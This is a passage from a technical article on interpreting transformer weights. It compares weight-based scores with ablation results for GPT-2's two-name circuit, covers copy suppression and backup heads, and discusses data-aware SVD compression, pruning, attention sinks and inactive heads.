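where the $\theta_i$ are the angles between the spaces. For heads in GPT-2 small it runs from 0, when the spaces are perpendicular, to 64, when they coincide, and two random spaces would score about 5.3. In the example above the kernel is 1 in both cases, because the heads share one direction either way. Rescaling value weights against output weights doesn't affect it, since the space stays the same.

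GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. Across all of them, the two scores agree well, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either score, the correlation is between −0.25 and 0.19. Some of that drop is an artefact of selection, since a pair that is high on only one score is still included, but the two methods do produce very different lists of the strongest connections.

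The projection kernel's list fits what researchers know about the two-name task better than the composition score's list does. One of the kernel's strongest links runs from an S-inhibition head to the queries of a name mover, and others run from the same head to two of the backup name movers. The weights therefore show, without any ablation, that the backups are wired to receive the signal that steers the name mover. The top composition scores involved 16 heads with a labelled role and 30 without one. This is limited evidence against the composition score, because most of the labels come from a single task and an unlabelled pair may work together on another. For connections to later heads' values, the projection kernel also found only one link between labelled heads.

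Neither score has a sign. In the three-head toy model, head B had a gain of −0.8 on A's output, which made it a counterweight, but a gain of +0.8 would give the same composition score and projection kernel. These scores can narrow down which heads might respond to an ablation, but predicting the direction of the response requires following the product through to the logits. The projection kernel also counts a shared direction in full even if both heads barely use it. *Talking Heads* (2024) takes a finer approach, using the singular vectors of heads to study how layers communicate through a few narrow subspaces.

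### Reading past an MLP layer

Both pair scores assume that one head's output reaches the other directly through the residual stream, but most transformers have MLP layers along the way. Elhage and colleagues point out that their method of multiplying weights does not work through these layers. In a model without MLPs, if the attention patterns are fixed, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, apart from normalisation, and an analyst can expand them into separate paths. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to every neuron, so no single matrix describes what passes through it.

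The MLP layers in McCann's small bracket model use ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, so each layer acts as an ordinary matrix as long as the same neurons stay active. Each combination of active neurons has its own matrix, and the input determines which one applies. Over 220,738 sampled activations, McCann counted 67,313 combinations in the first layer and 145,834 in the second.

One can still analyze the weights on either side of the MLP nonlinearity. Multiplying a neuron's input weights by a head's OV matrix shows how that head affects the neuron's pre-activation, and for the last MLP layer, multiplying the neuron's output weights by the unembedding shows how the neuron affects the logits. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (Xue and Andrzejak, 2026) decomposes the MLP weights of GPT-2 models along these lines. It pairs a singular vector that detects an input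 pattern with an output vector that the detector modulates, and reports finding the dominant pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that train an auxiliary model. The decomposition needs no data, but measuring how much each pair contributes to a prediction requires an input. Because the nonlinearity acts on individual neurons and a singular direction mixes many of them, a detector's effect may also depend on what else is active.

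### Proving a model's accuracy

The strictest use of weights is to prove that a model works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for transformers with one layer, one head and no MLP, trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 such models from different random starting points and wrote 102 proof strategies, each of which computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a model's weights.

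The weights implement a simple algorithm. After multiplication by the embeddings, the QK matrix has one singular value of about 7,800, and the next is about 13. Its effective rank is therefore below 1.5, although the whole task depends on this matrix. The one strong direction makes the head attend more to larger numbers, whatever number it is attending from. Each increase of 1 in the number multiplies the attention by about 3.4. The OV matrix then copies whatever the head attends to.

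A proof can use more or less of this explanation:

| What the proof uses | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, it checks every input | 99.92% | $2^{47}$ |
| The split into QK, OV and direct paths | 95.3% | $2^{25}$ |
| Most of the explanation | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ |
| Also the single strong QK direction | 67.5% | $2^{22}$ |

Splitting the model into paths reduces the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million, because the proof only has to consider sequences with at most three different numbers and can assume the worst case for their order. The proof in the last row needs roughly twice as many operations as the one above it, so relying on the single strong direction doesn't reduce the computation here.

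Proofs that take less compute give weaker guarantees because they have to allow for whatever the explanation leaves out. In what Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation, the proof gives the unexplained parts the values that would hurt the model most. Unlike an ordinary ablation, this doesn't depend on which replacement the experimenter picks or how a damaged network happens to respond. But small unexplained errors compound when the proof assumes each is as harmful as possible. If the proof bounds what remains of the QK matrix only by its singular values, the guarantee drops to 28.4%, and doing the same for the direct path leaves almost no guarantee. These models also have no later layers and no final normalisation, so they could not self-repair. A proof for a model with backups would have to track how they respond, and the compounding errors make such a proof unlikely any time soon.

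Even here the weights are not quite enough to determine accuracy, which is an average over inputs. Gross and colleagues assume that every sequence is equally likely. Their method extends to other distributions, but somebody has to supply one, and the choice can matter a great deal. The OV matrix copies numbers reliably only from about 7 upwards. With uniform inputs, all four numbers fall below that about once in 7,000 sequences, so the weakness hardly affects the guarantee. If someone compared only numbers from 0 to 6, the same weights might give many wrong answers. The weights determine only what the head writes for each number it attends to. Similarly, the weights of the 25 newly identified heads determine what those heads would do with a name or a country, but whether they ever receive one depends on the text.

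## Weight readings and interventions compared on the same components

Researchers have both analysed the weights of several heads in GPT-2 small's two-name circuit and intervened on those heads, so we can check whether the weight readings predict the intervention results. The best-studied is head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero), one of the two negative name movers, which lower the right name's logit. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained what such a head does on ordinary text and how it contributes to self-repair.

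### Copy suppression in head 10.7

On their account, when earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the text, head 10.7 attends back to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again, and suppressing "love" leaves more probability for "war". On ordinary text this reduces the model's average loss. In the two-name task, however, the predicted word is the right answer, so the same behaviour lowers the margin. Copy suppression also produces self-repair, because ablating the name movers weakens the prediction and the head then suppresses it less.

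To look for this behaviour in the weights, McDougall and colleagues needed a vector to represent each token. They used the output of the first MLP layer when it receives only that token's embedding, because later layers of GPT-2 small seem to identify tokens mainly by this output. When they deleted the original embedding from the residual stream after that layer, the model's loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. Computing these vectors requires running one layer on every token in the vocabulary, but it doesn't require any text.

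Multiplying the token vectors by the head's OV matrix and the unembedding shows how attending to any token changes every logit. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the attended token is among the ten whose logits fall the most. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of" and "their". The weights also predicted the head's output well on real text. Across all cases where the head gave an earlier token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.24% of the time.

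For the QK matrix, McDougall and colleagues set the query to a token's unembedding vector, as if the residual stream predicted that token and contained nothing else. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the head's attention score was highest for the same token. The head evidently compares a prediction with the earlier text, rather than just attending to repeats of the current token. GPT-2 small uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so the 95.72% result fits both explanations, but the match was much weaker when they used the first-MLP vectors for both the query and the key.

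The QK test can also be used to search for heads. The researchers ran it on every head in GPT-2 medium, and the two that stood out were among the three heads that wrote most strongly against the correct name in the two-name task.

### How much of the head's behaviour this explains

Both percentages describe the head's response to artificial inputs. To test the explanation on real text, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does. At each position, they kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with a mean. From what remained, they kept only the part that lowered the attended token's own logit. They then calculated

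$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{restricted}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}$$

Here $D$ is the average KL divergence of the model's predictions from those of the intact model. $D_{\text{restricted}}$ is its value when the head can only suppress copies, and $D_{\text{removed}}$ its value when mean ablation removes the head's entire direct effect. The result was 76.9%. Restricting only what the head writes preserved 81.1% of its effect, and restricting only which tokens it draws on preserved 95.2%.

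The 76.9% figure depends on a real run as well as the weights, because the rule for choosing tokens uses the model's intermediate predictions. A closer test of the QK reading computed the head's attention using only the parts of the residual stream along the relevant unembedding vectors. This preserved 25% of the head's effect, even with its OV side left intact. Including related word forms and fitting a scale and an offset for every token raised the share to 61%. The QK matrix does what the idealised test suggests when the query is a pure prediction of one token, but real queries contain other signals that also affect attention.

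The result also depends on the measure. Copy suppression explained only 45% of head 10.7's effect when McDougall and colleagues counted absolute changes in loss. Many other late heads also kept more than half of their effect under the same restrictions, although none kept as much as head 10.7. So the score of 76.9% distinguishes this head less than it seems to, and the detailed weight readings are better evidence for what the head does.

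### The share of self-repair

McDougall and colleagues also measured how much copy suppression contributes to self-repair in the two-name task. For each head $c$ after the name movers, they took its direct contribution to the margin before the ablation, $x_c$, and afterwards, $y_c$. Its share of the repair is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

The two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, together account for 39% on one narrow task, so this figure doesn't apply to head 10.7 alone or to self-repair in general. It fits reasonably well with the measurements of Gong and colleagues, in which the eight backups supplied about half of the total gain in direct effect and other heads supplied the rest. The negative name movers could supply most of that other half, but this is only a rough estimate because the two set-ups differ.

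The 39% figure comes from an intervention, and the weights help explain it. If the name movers' prediction draws the negative heads to the right name, changing that prediction should redirect their attention. McDougall and colleagues replaced the signal from the name movers with one from prompts containing unrelated names. Head 10.7 then gave the right name only 0.08 more attention than the wrong one, and head 11.10 gave it only 0.0006 more.

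Ahmad and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by gradually replacing the activity of two name movers, 9.6 and 9.9, with their activity when the names are exchanged. Of the ten later heads they tested, 10.7 had the steepest response, with a slope of −0.886, seven times the next largest. This would be expected if 10.7 suppresses whatever the name movers predict.

The response of head 11.10 first fell and then rose. It depended on head 10.7, which was also changing. When Ahmad and colleagues included 10.7 in the swap, the response of 11.10 became nearly linear and its slope almost quadrupled. McDougall and colleagues had found the same dependence: ablating 10.7 left more of the prediction for 11.10 to suppress. The two heads have similar functions, but 10.7 partly masks the response of 11.10. A weight reading of the direct connection from the name movers to 11.10 would not show this masking.

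### Ranking couplings from the checkpoint

Head 10.7 is a single, unusually clear case. Ahmad and colleagues also tested whether weights could predict the strength of the response across many components in the true-or-false task. In each of four models, one or two core neurons carry much of the verdict, and the slope $\gamma$ measures how a later direction's contribution changes with the core's signal. For every later direction, the researchers compared the vector that the core writes with the vectors along which the direction reads the stream:

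$$a = \max_{v,\,c} \frac{|v \cdot w_c|}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert w_c\rVert}, \qquad z = \frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $w_c$ is what core neuron $c$ writes and $v$ is one of the direction's read vectors, with normalisation gains folded in. The calculation uses no text, and its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ come from 2,000 random readers in the same layer. A $z$ of 10 means the alignment is ten standard deviations above the average for those readers.

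Ahmad and colleagues then compared the ranking by $z$ with the ranking by measured slope, ignoring the slope's sign:

| Model | Later directions tested | Rank correlation between $z$ and the size of $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 20 | 0.555 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22 | 0.823 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16 | 0.815 |
| Mistral 7B | 23 | 0.729 |

These correlations are high for a test that doesn't require running the model, and shuffled pairings rarely produced correlations as high. But the test only ranks the directions. A direction with twice the $z$ of another need not have twice the slope, and $z$ gives no threshold above which a direction will repair a meaningful amount of damage.

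The test also cannot distinguish a neuron that passes on the core's signal (a relay) from one that opposes it (a counterweight). Two neurons that read the core's signal for "true" equally strongly have the same $z$, even if one promotes the word "true" and the other promotes "false". Following each neuron's output to the logits would not be enough to determine the sign of its effect. The neurons in these four models multiply two separate readings of the residual stream, so the effect of a stronger core signal also depends on what else the stream contains.

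Neuron L19.n11056 in Mistral's layer 19 shows how a close match can mislead. Its $z$ of 10.1 is among the highest in the experiment, but the core can't influence it. One of Mistral's two core neurons is in the same layer and the other is in layer 20, so neither writes to the stream before L19.n11056 reads it. Its activation did not change when Ahmad and colleagues intervened on the core. Its measured slope was 0.0002, about 1/166 of what the trend among later directions would predict.

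Comparing layer numbers is enough to exclude this neuron, and Ahmad and colleagues left all such cases out of their correlations. The example still matters for the remaining cases because it shows that two components can be closely aligned without any signal passing between them. Perhaps many components read and write along a shared direction for truth, in which case some later directions could match the core's output even if most of what they read comes from elsewhere. Position in the network still makes a difference, since 13 of the 16 directions that the core couldn't reach had smaller slopes than their alignment would predict.

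One exception, the Qwen neuron L22.n9609, had a larger slope than predicted, although its own activation never changed. It is in the same layer as the first core neuron and two layers before the second, so it may send part of its signal through the second. Holding that core neuron's value fixed would then block this part of the signal. So the slope can measure a change in how the network uses a direction's output even when the direction itself doesn't respond, and alignment with the core's output cannot predict this change.

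It is also unclear whether the test predicts the response to an intervention or only finds directions that matter for the verdict. The rank correlation between $z$ and a direction's contribution in the intact model is 0.68 to 0.86, about as high as the correlation between $z$ and the slope. The contribution and the slope are hard to separate because the intact contribution is the intercept plus the slope. Ahmad and colleagues refitted the slopes without the intact run and still found correlations of 0.43 to 0.83, but they don't claim that the weights encode the slope alone.

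### Routes through attention

The wiring test covers signals that enter a neuron or pass through a head's value weights, but it misses signals that change where a head attends. This is a serious gap for the two-name circuit, because the name movers affect later heads largely by changing where those heads attend.

For GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues therefore calculated composition scores instead, between what the name movers write and the queries, keys and values of each of the ten later heads. The query scores had a rank correlation of 0.818 with the sizes of the slopes, while the correlations for the key and value scores were about −0.25 and −0.26. Leaving out head 11.10, whose response depends on head 10.7, raised the query correlation to 0.917.

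Ten heads in one circuit are a small sample, but the result makes sense because a later head mainly takes information from a name mover about where to attend, and this information enters through the later head's queries. An analyst who used only the value route would have missed the connection in the circuit where researchers first observed self-repair. The right weight measure depends on the mechanism, which earlier interventions had already suggested in this case.

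### Finding the backups without removing the name movers

Wang and colleagues identified the backup name movers after ablating the name movers, so their list can't show whether anyone could have found the backups beforehand. The second reference set, which Gong and colleagues built from the intact model, allows a fairer test. The weights can supply only one of its three criteria:

| Criterion | Evidence needed |
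|---|---|
| The head can copy a name to the output | OV weights |
| The head attends from the final position to the right name | Prompts run through the intact model |
| The head currently contributes little to the answer | Prompts run through the intact model |

Selecting heads by copy score alone might also include ones that copy names only in other contexts, and applying the attention criterion requires knowing which word is the answer.

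Two of the five dormant heads in this set, 11.1 and 11.6, are not on Wang and colleagues' list but may also be backups. To check the five heads, Gong and colleagues then removed the name movers and compared the five with other heads in the same layers that had caused similar effects when ablated alone. The direct contribution of the dormant heads rose by 0.187 on average, against 0.047 for the comparison heads. Preventing the dormant heads from responding reduced the margin by 0.514, against 0.134 for the comparison heads. Ahmad and colleagues also found a clearly negative slope for head 11.6, which they count as a backup.

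Gong and colleagues varied the number of name-copying heads they considered and how weak a head's contribution had to be. All 20 resulting sets passed the causal check, so the selection did not depend on one particular cut-off. This is good evidence that one can find likely backups before ablating anything, although the method used an intact run as well as the weights.

Ranking heads only by their attention to the right name also did well, with an AUC of 0.96 on Wang and colleagues' list, partly because all eight backups are in the last three layers, as are many of the heads that attend to the name. When Gong and colleagues ranked only the heads in those layers, the AUC fell to 0.788, while conditional co-ablation still reached 0.909. So attention patterns distinguish backups from heads across the whole network much better than from other late heads, which are the plausible alternatives.

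Gong and colleagues list the projection kernel, which measures overlap between two heads' weight spaces, among their comparison methods, but they don't give its backup-recovery score, which would have been a useful, fully weight-based comparison here. Results from Yamagiwa and colleagues suggest that the kernel would be a weak detector alone. They ranked all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small to test whether heads with the same role have similar weights. The kernel had an AUC of 0.809, but its average precision, which penalises false matches near the top of a ranking, was only 0.047. That was better than the composition score's 0.013, and true matches are rare, since only 15 of the 10,296 pairs consist of two induction heads. Still, an analyst who started from a known name mover and looked for similar heads would probably have to examine many unrelated ones.

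### Reading a backup's response from its weights

Similar weights are only indirect evidence for a backup. What matters is whether the head would do more without the name movers, and McDougall and colleagues looked for this response in the weights. Let $T$ contain the token vectors for 141 names. For each pair of a name mover and a later head, they computed

$$M = T^\top W_{OV}^\top\, W_{QK}\, T$$

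where $W_{OV}$ belongs to the name mover and $W_{QK}$ to the later head. An entry of $M$ shows how copying one name changes the later head's attention score for another, and the diagonal shows the effect on the name just copied. If the diagonal entry typically ranks near 1 among the 141 names, the name mover's output draws the later head to that name. If it ranks near 141, the output steers the head away from it.

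The negative heads and the backups had opposite patterns, and combining these with their OV matrices predicts how each should respond:

| Later head | Effect of the name mover's output on its attention to the name | Effect of its own output on the name's logit | Expected change in the margin if the name mover is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative name mover | More attention | Lowers it | Increase, because it suppresses the name less |
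| Backup name mover | Less attention | Raises it | Increase, because it copies the name more |

This reading gives the sign, which the wiring test does not, and it agrees with the negative slopes that Ahmad and colleagues measured in this circuit. It also explains how a head that supports the right answer can still be a counterweight. The name mover's output reduces the backup's attention to the name, even though both heads promote that name.

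The reading depends on multiplying through the name mover's whole output. McDougall and colleagues removed the part of that output that directly predicts the right name and passed the change to later heads' queries. This had little effect on most backup heads' contributions to the margin. Some other part of the output must control those heads, so an analyst who interpreted the name mover only by the words it promotes would miss the signal. The matrix $M$ includes the other parts but doesn't show what they represent.

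Two of the eight backup heads on Wang and colleagues' list, 9.0 and 9.7, don't fit this account. They are in layer 9 and the name movers are in layers 9 and 10, so no name mover can send them a signal, whatever its weights. If the measured contribution of either head grows after the ablation, the cause must be the final rescaling or a change in how later components use its output.

Heads 10.1 and 10.6 are the two backups with strong projection-kernel links from an S-inhibition head. In Ahmad and colleagues' main analysis, neither had a slope distinguishable from zero, although all ten heads had reliable slopes under another choice of reference. Gong and colleagues removed all three name movers and found that the direct contribution of 10.6 rose from 0.07 to 0.21. Ahmad and colleagues instead swapped the names that two of the name movers were copying, which leaves those heads active. A backup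 that responds to the absence of any copied name might react to the removal but not to the swap. If so, even a correct reading of the connection would not be enough to predict the head's response unless the intervention were also specified.

Weights can therefore help identify a backup before anyone ablates a component, if the analyst already knows the primary heads and what they copy. In this circuit, the weights show which later heads could copy a name and which would attend to it more if a name mover stopped writing. McDougall and colleagues plotted the attention ranks for all heads in layers 10 and 11, but they did not report how accurately these ranks would separate backups from other heads in a blind search. The weights alone also don't show whether a candidate is dormant on a given prompt, or whether it will supply enough of the answer to matter. Running the model intact can show whether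 the candidate is dormant, but measuring the repair requires an intervention.

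## Measurements of what the weights leave out: which inputs occur

When we rank a matrix's directions by gain, we implicitly assume that the model's internal vectors are equally large in every direction. In trained models, their size varies greatly between directions, and a short calculation shows that this can badly distort the ranking.

### Average energy

Let $x$ be the vector that a weight matrix $W$ reads, and let $C$ be the average of $xx^\top$ over the inputs the model meets (the second-moment matrix). The average squared length of the output, or its energy, is

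$$\mathbb{E}\lVert Wx\rVert^2 = \operatorname{tr}(W C W^\top) = \sum_k \sigma_k^2\,\big(v_k^\top C\, v_k\big)$$

The first expression comes from writing $\lVert Wx\rVert^2$ as $\operatorname{tr}(Wxx^\top W^\top)$ and averaging over inputs. The second comes from inserting the singular value decomposition of $W$, where the cross terms vanish because the output directions are perpendicular. The factor $v_k^\top C\, v_k$ is the average squared size of the input along $v_k$. If this average were 1 in every direction, the energy would be $\sum_k \sigma_k^2$, which depends on the weights alone.

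Suppose a matrix has two channels with gains of 3 and 1, so their static energies are 9 and 1. The inputs average zero along both input directions, with a variance of 0.01 along the first and 4 along the second. The energies in use are then 9 × 0.01 = 0.09 and 1 × 4 = 4. Based on the weights alone, the first channel should supply 90% of the output energy, but it supplies about 2% on these inputs.

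For a head's OV matrix, $x$ is the attention-weighted average $\sum_j A_{ij}x_j$ of the vectors at the positions the head attends to. $C$ therefore depends on the head's attention as well as on the text, so two heads with identical OV matrices can write very different amounts.

Real activations seem to be concentrated in this way. *Lillama* (2024) reports that transformer activations are closer to low rank than the weights are, meaning they vary mainly along a limited number of directions. A matrix with a high effective rank may therefore carry far fewer kinds of information in practice than its weights allow.

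*DRONE* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the extreme case with a full-rank five-by-five matrix whose inputs all lie in one plane. A rank-2 matrix gives exactly the same output as the original on each of those inputs. An analyst who decomposed the original matrix would find five working channels and could not tell from the weights alone that two are enough.

### Compression as a test of ranking by gain

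Engineers often compress a language model by keeping the singular directions with the highest gain in each weight matrix and deleting the rest. This also tests whether ranking directions by gain identifies the ones the model relies on. If it does, deleting the others should do little harm.

Truncating the weight matrices of BERT, a language model from 2018, with plain SVD did a lot of harm. Chen and colleagues chose ranks at which their own method, which minimises the error in a matrix's output on real inputs, lowered accuracy by about 3%, then used the same ranks for plain SVD. On a task that asks whether two questions are duplicates, the intact model scored 90.9, the data-aware version 89.4 and the plain version 50.8. On judging whether sentences are grammatical, the scores were 53.4, 52.5 and 12.4. Retraining raised the plain version's score on the second task only to 24.4. Choosing the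 ranks to suit the data-aware method favours it, but the comparison shows that the model relied heavily on directions with low gain.

Later methods made the link to the energy formula explicit. *SVD-LLM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) finds a matrix $S$ for which $SS^\top$ equals the inputs' second-moment matrix up to a constant, and decomposes $WS$ instead of $W$. This step is called whitening. The squared singular values of $WS$ add up to the energy in use, and deleting one direction adds exactly its squared singular value to the squared output error. In the example with gains of 3 and 1, $WS$ has singular values of 0.3 and 2, so SVD-LLM would keep the second channel, while plain SVD would keep the first.

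The table below gives perplexities for LLaMA-7B with 20% of its parameters removed. Perplexity roughly measures how many tokens the model's prediction is spread across, so lower is better. The last row comes from *SVD-LLM V2* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2025).

| Method | What it uses besides the weights | WikiText-2 | C4 (web text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | – | 5.68 | 7.34 |
| Plain SVD | Nothing | 20,061 | 18,800 |
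| ASVD | Average size of each input entry | 11.14 | 15.93 |
| SVD-LLM | Second moments of the inputs | 7.94 | 15.84 |
| SVD-LLM V2 | The same, with a separate rank for each matrix | 7.12 | 10.47 |

Plain SVD made the model unusable, but methods that used 256 samples of text did not. Storing a square matrix of width $d$ as two factors of rank $r$ takes $2rd$ numbers instead of $d^2$, so cutting storage by 20% means deleting 60% of the directions.

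The case against reading weights is still weaker than the figure of 20,061 suggests. These methods decompose each stored matrix separately, so for attention heads they work with partly arbitrary singular values. Some of the unevenness in the inputs probably also comes from the learned normalisation gains, which a careful analyst would fold into the weights. The damage also shrinks as models get larger. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that plain SVD gave a perplexity of 946 for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, 54 for the 30-billion model and 11.27 for the 65-billion one.

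Compression is also an ablation, so later layers may have offset part of the damage. That would make every method in the table look better than it should, but it could explain the gap between plain and data-aware SVD only if later layers compensated far better for one kind of deletion than for the other.

### What the energy formula misses

A channel can write a lot without affecting the answer. *Zero Sum SVD* (2026) makes this objection to whitening, arguing that a small error in a layer's output doesn't directly measure the effect on the model's loss. Tang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *GA-SVD*, therefore add a second matrix. If compression changes the weights by $\Delta W$, they approximate the increase in loss as

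$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma_s\, \Delta W\, \Sigma_x\, \Delta W^\top\big)$$

Here $\Sigma_x$ is the second-moment matrix of the inputs, and $\Sigma_s$ is the second-moment matrix of the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. $\Sigma_s$ measures how sensitive the model is to a change in each output direction.

Sensitivities can reverse the ranking again. If the model is 100 times as sensitive to the first channel's output direction as to the second's, weighting by sensitivity changes the energies from 0.09 and 4 to 9 and 4, and the first channel ranks first again. The ranking by gain would then be right, but only by coincidence.

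The choice of text matters too. Tang and colleagues observe that a model compressed with SVD-LLM loses more on tasks that require generating text, such as writing code, than on multiple-choice questions. Their method collects its statistics from text generated by an already compressed model, because this is the kind of input the model will process. The method outperformed earlier SVD-based methods on both kinds of task. The distribution that $C$ should describe therefore depends partly on the model's own output, and editing the weights changes it.

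### Pruning single weights

Pruning offers a similar comparison for individual weights. The traditional approach, magnitude pruning, deletes the smallest ones. *Wanda++* (2025) points out that this assumes input features of similar size. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, drop the assumption and score each weight as

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

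where $\lVert X_j\rVert_2$ is the overall size of input feature $j$ across a set of sample texts. Apart from a constant, the square of this score is $W_{ij}^2 C_{jj}$, the energy formula applied to one weight. The correction can be large, because language models above about 6 billion parameters have a few features roughly 100 times bigger than the rest.

Sun and colleagues deleted half the weights in the linear layers of several models and measured average accuracy over seven tasks. LLaMA-7B fell from 59.99% to 46.94% with magnitude pruning and to 54.21% with their method, Wanda. LLaMA-65B fell from 66.97% to 62.74% with magnitude pruning and to 66.67% with Wanda. Part of Wanda's advantage may come from how it groups weights rather than from its use of inputs. It compares each weight only with others that feed the same output, and Sun and colleagues found that this grouping also improves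 magnitude pruning.

Results from both kinds of compression on the 2023 LLaMA models suggest that a static ranking works better in very large models than in smaller ones, though it still does worse than a ranking that uses data. It is unclear whether this trend continues in current models.

### Heads that are idle on most text

Averages over a whole dataset can hide heads that matter only for one kind of text. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to contribute must still attend somewhere. Many such heads attend almost entirely to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Their OV matrices write very little from that position, so these heads add almost nothing to the residual stream.

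*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) reproduced this in a transformer with one layer and one head. The model learned to predict strings of characters in which the next character usually depended only on the current one, but after any of three trigger characters, the string repeated the character before the trigger. The trained head attended to the preceding character at a trigger and to the start token everywhere else. Zeroing the attention layer ruined the copying and left the other predictions unaffected.

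Guo and colleagues attribute the attention sink to a feedback loop in training. The less a head writes from the start token, the less attending there disturbs the output, so the head attends there more. Training then further shrinks what the head writes from that token. When they replaced the softmax with a function that lets all attention weights be zero, the sinks disappeared from the toy model.

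In Llama 2 7B, head 25 in layer 16 switches in the same way between kinds of text. It attends to the first token throughout samples from Wikipedia but to other tokens in code from GitHub. Zeroing the head clearly raised the model's loss on code but hardly changed the loss on Wikipedia. A researcher who tested only on prose would have concluded that the head was useless, and a weight-only score would be the same for both kinds of text.

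An analyst can tell from the weights whether such a head can be idle. A token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the vector at the first position is the same in every text that opens with the same start token. The analyst can compute that vector once and multiply it by the head's OV matrix to see whether attending there would bring the head's output close to zero. Whether the head is idle at a given position, however, depends on the query that the text produces.

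### Counting inactive heads

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, counted inactive heads in 14 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each of twelve measures of inactivity, they zeroed the heads that looked inactive on the current input and tested the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

On average, 12.2% of the heads could be zeroed while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. The figure ranged from 5.8% in one Qwen2.5 model to 20.6% in one OLMo-2 model. Selecting heads by their attention to the first token, the usual criterion, found only 4.6% on average. The most reliable measure was the length of a head's output relative to the average for its layer.

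Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose a new set of heads to zero for every input, so a head zeroed on one question could be active on the next. These percentages therefore do not mean that an eighth of the heads are dispensable. Because the test is an ablation, later layers may also have compensated for some of the zeroed heads, although heads with small outputs leave little to compensate for. The researchers also measured each head's output before it passed through the output weights, so the measure depends on the arbitrary scale of the value weights.

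How much the idle heads vary with the text depends on how idleness is measured. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared measures in one OLMo-2 model, setting the thresholds so that each measure flagged 15% of all heads. When they used attention to the first token, the idle heads on MMLU were mostly in late layers, with more than 60% of layer 23 idle. On PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, many were in early layers, with more than half of layer 3 idle. When they used the length of each head's output vector, the share of idle heads in each layer barely changed between datasets. Some of the apparent dependence on input is therefore an artefact of looking only at attention. However, a layer could have the same share of idle heads on two datasets even if different heads were idle.

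MLP neurons can be idle too. If a ReLU neuron's weighted input is negative on every text the model processes, the neuron never fires, and the size of its output weights is irrelevant. The weights alone are not enough to tell whether this happens. If the neuron has no bias term, reversing the sign of an input vector turns a negative weighted input into a positive one, so some vector would always make the neuron fire, but text may never produce such a vector.

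### What a neuron writes and when it fires

Even for an active neuron, the output weights are only half of the story. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, measures the direct effect of individual MLP neurons and individual channels of attention heads on each token's logit. For component $u$, it is

$$\kappa_u = a_u\,(c_u \cdot g_t)$$

where $a_u$ is its activation on the current input, $c_u$ is the fixed vector of weights along which it writes, and $g_t$ is the readout direction for token $t$, including the final normalisation. Reading a neuron by the tokens that its output weights promote uses $c_u$ and leaves out $a_u$.

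Suppose a neuron's output weights raise "Paris" slightly more than "London", but the neuron fires strongly only when the model is about to predict "London". An analyst who read only its weights would call it a Paris neuron, although in practice it supports "London". In Oskin's measurements, a component's output weights and the contexts in which it is active have roughly equal influence on the set of tokens it supports. The output weights alone narrow the candidates to about a seventh of the vocabulary, which is about 7,000 tokens for a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's (50,000).

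The activation can also be positive or negative. In models whose MLP layers multiply two readings of the residual stream, as most recent ones do, nearly half of the components behind a prediction have a negative activation, so they support the tokens that their output weights seem to suppress. This fits with Ahmad and colleagues finding it difficult to predict from weights whether a neuron would support or oppose a signal.

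Weights are better at showing what makes a neuron fire. Oskin used them to predict the eight tokens that activate a neuron most strongly and recovered 58.9% of the true set, 37 times the rate expected by chance. Agreement was weaker further down the list. The method is not purely static, because it compares the neuron's input weights with each token's average internal vector, which must be computed by running the model on text.

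Only a small part of a model seems to decide any one prediction. Oskin trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small, which has about 46,000 components by this count. On average, 53 of them account for 90% of the net contribution to a prediction. Keeping eight components at the final position and zeroing the rest there was enough to produce the same token. Keeping eight random components instead did not produce that token for any of 115 predictions.

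The other components were not necessarily idle. Oskin estimates that three quarters of what a layer adds to the residual stream is a fixed linear function of what was already there, regardless of what the model is about to predict. A ranking by output energy would include this fixed part, so even a measure that uses real inputs can be a poor guide to which components determined the answer.

### Different prompts, different circuits

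The parts that matter also change between prompts for the same task. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced how GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B solve the two-name task, one prompt at a time. Their method starts from the heads that write the answer and asks why each attends where it does. Leaving normalisation aside, the score that a head at position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

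$$s_{ij} = \sum_m \sum_k (o_m \cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

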